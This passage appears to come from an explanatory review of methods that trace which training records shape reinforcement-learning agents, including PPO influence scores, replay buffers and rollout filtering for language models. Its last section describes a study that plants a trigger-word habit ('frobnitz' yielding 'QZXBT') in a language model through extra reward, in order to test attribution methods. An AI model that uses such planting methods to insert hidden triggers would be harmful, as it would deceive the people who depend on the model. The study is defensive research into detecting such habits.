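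A record's influence score can reverse when it is measured over several rounds instead of one. In LunarLander, where an agent must land a spacecraft, the researchers show two records that appear harmful in their own round but help over several. A record that steadies the lander may lower the target at first and still improve later behaviour. Single-round scores also tended to overrate records from late in an episode. If the two records are typical, a screen based on one round could mark an experience as working against a habit it helped to form.

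The researchers compared scores with retraining on Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated walking tasks. They trained for two consecutive rounds and removed 100 random subsets of 4,096 samples, one subset at a time. For each subset, they retrained 32 times and let the altered policy collect new data. The table gives the resulting rank correlations (LDS).

| Scores | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.031 | −0.063 |
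| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF, optimisation effect only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.192 | 0.218 |

RL-IF clearly improves on TracIn, but 0.2 is still a weak correlation. The predicted ranking accounts for only about 4% (0.2²) of the variation in the actual one. If the predicted and actual values are roughly normally distributed, the scores put two random subsets in the right order about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the error must come from noisy retraining, so the scores may be better than the test shows.

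The support is even weaker for explaining a single action. The test measured the effect of thousands of samples on a validation loss, while an explanation needs the effect of one or a few records on one action. The researchers describe single-record effects as usually too small to separate from chance. An LDS of 0.2 can justify using the scores to filter a large batch, where many small advantages add up, but not telling an engineer that the robot turned left because of the top-scoring record.

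The filtering results fit this. A method called RINSE scored the records from up to five rounds, removed the worst, and repeated those rounds on the saved batches. It matched standard PPO with 42.8% fewer newly collected batches on average, and needed less data than Hu and colleagues' filter in all six tasks. Because RINSE used only the optimisation effect and reused saved batches, each repetition was a replay in Rege's terms.

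### Does the change in later data matter?

The sampling effect adds at most 0.001 in the table but reverses the sign in Rege's bandit. These results are compatible because they come from very different conditions.

In the bandit, one reward in round 2 moves the probability of arm 1 from 0.5 to 0.98, and PPO is designed to prevent steps that large. Rege also proves that the gap between replay and recollection shrinks with the square of the learning rate, provided the steps are small and no action's probability gets close to 0 or 1. The learning rate on Ant and HalfCheetah was 0.0001, so one would expect a small gap over two rounds from Rege's theorem, though it covers only bandits.

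The data also has little time to change in two rounds, because the altered policy collects only one new batch. A full training run on these tasks lasted 500 rounds. With a constant learning rate, Rege's upper limit on the gap grows with the square of the number of rounds remaining, so the limit is about 250,000 times higher with 499 rounds left than with one. The actual gap may grow much more slowly, but a two-round test can't measure how fast it grows.

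*RL-IF* includes a theorem that bounds the sampling effect over longer periods. The theorem assumes that the learning rate falls from round to round and is small compared with the curvature of the loss. For Ant, *RL-IF* reports a curvature of about 2,400 and at least 20 training steps per round. The quantity that must stay below 1 is therefore at least $20 \times 0.0001 \times 2{,}400 = 4.8$, so Ant doesn't meet this condition. The theorem also compares the overall size of the two effects, not their contributions to a particular score. If a record's optimisation effect on the target is near zero, a small sampling effect can still determine the sign of the score.

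There is another reason to be cautious about the equal LDS values. In practice, the program replaces $\nabla \log P$ with the gradient of the policy's log-probability for each recorded action. This accounts for the agent choosing different actions in the states it visited, but not for it reaching different states. For the delivery robot, the program would not capture the difference between a thousand trips through the left-hand corridors and a thousand through the right. The retraining runs included changes in which states the agent reached, so if those changes were important, both versions of RL-IF would have failed to account for them and scored equally low.

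In FrozenLake, the sampling term did seem to help. The researchers compared the scores with the effects of single deletions over two rounds, again letting the altered policy collect new data. The average correlation was 0.687 with both effects, 0.461 with the optimisation effect alone, and 0.538 with TracIn. The first two differ by only about 1.4 standard errors if treated as independent, so this result is only suggestive. The learning rate was 50 times higher than on Ant, and the loss was much less curved. The researchers say it is still unclear when sampling effects become dominant.

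An experiment could show whether the sampling effect matters for a given task. The experimenter would save an agent partway through training, remove a group of records, and continue training in two ways, once with the original later batches (replay) and once with newly collected ones (recollection). Unaltered agents would continue in the same two ways for comparison. After 1, 2, 5, 20 and 100 rounds, the experimenter would measure the probability of a chosen action in a chosen state, averaged over many seeds. If the effects of removal under replay and recollection stayed close, engineers could safely ignore the sampling effect for that task. If they diverged or had opposite signs, replay-based scores would be misleading as explanations. Repeating the experiment at several learning rates would show where the two effects begin to differ. *RL-IF* reports both kinds of retraining, but in separate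 experiments, with fixed data for up to five rounds and new data for only two.

### Experiences that stay in a replay buffer

PPO discards each batch after use. Other agents keep past experiences in a *replay buffer* and train on them repeatedly, so one experience can keep affecting the weights for a long time. *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimates an experience's influence without retraining. The method assigns each experience a random half of the network's parameters and switches off the other half whenever the agent trains on that experience. It then runs the agent with only the half that did not train on the experience and compares the result with the full network's.

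On a simulated humanoid this took about a day, compared with an estimated 462 days for retraining without each experience in turn. Hiraoka and colleagues checked whether the half that had trained on an experience did better on that experience. It did more than 90% of the time for value estimates and more than 70% for the policy, where chance is 50%. This is a minimal test because it checks only the direction of an experience's effect on itself. They didn't compare the influence estimates with actual retraining.

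Deleting the influence of harmful experiences improved agents that were performing badly. As training went on, the oldest experiences came to have the most influence on the value estimates, so a display limited to recent experience could omit the most influential ones. But the method can't undo an early experience's effect on what the agent collected afterwards. Both halves of the network learn from that later data, so the estimate is closer to the effect of retraining on the same data without the experience than to the effect of collecting new data without it.

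### A planted habit in a language model

Developers also use online reinforcement learning to train language models, where each record is a complete answer, called a rollout. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) dropped rollouts whose gradients pointed away from the gradient of a set of human-preferred solutions. Across five models, accuracy on school mathematics problems was 6 to 13 points higher than with ordinary PPO. As with CUPID's robot demonstrations, this improvement doesn't establish which rollouts produced a particular answer.

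Nautiyal (2026) tested that directly in *Which Rollout Taught It That?* by planting a habit with a known cause. Nautiyal first showed a model a few examples in which the nonsense word "frobnitz" led to the reply "QZXBT". During early reinforcement learning, a program then gave extra reward to some of the rollouts that contained this reply. A good attribution method should rank the rewarded rollouts highest.

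Several methods mostly identified the training steps in which the model learned something, rather than the rollouts that taught it the habit. Between 38% and 42% of the rollouts they ranked highest were planted, compared with about 9% by chance. But ranking training steps by gradient size, without reference to the habit, did as well or better on two of three seeds. The training method compares several answers to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing when they all receive the same reward. The extra reward created differences between answers, which led to larger gradients. A method modelled on Hu and colleagues' approach found none of the planted rollouts because it searched only recent ones, and the planted ones all came early.

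Scoring rollouts individually gave unstable results. With one trained model, a rollout containing the habit outranked a similar one without it 62% of the time. When Nautiyal generated new rollouts from the same model, the figure was 53%, which was not clearly better than chance.

Retraining gave clearer evidence. In an earlier version of the experiment, which gave the extra reward throughout training, Nautiyal removed the rewarded rollouts and trained again. The share of 20 test prompts that triggered the habit fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts at random did not change the share on any seed.
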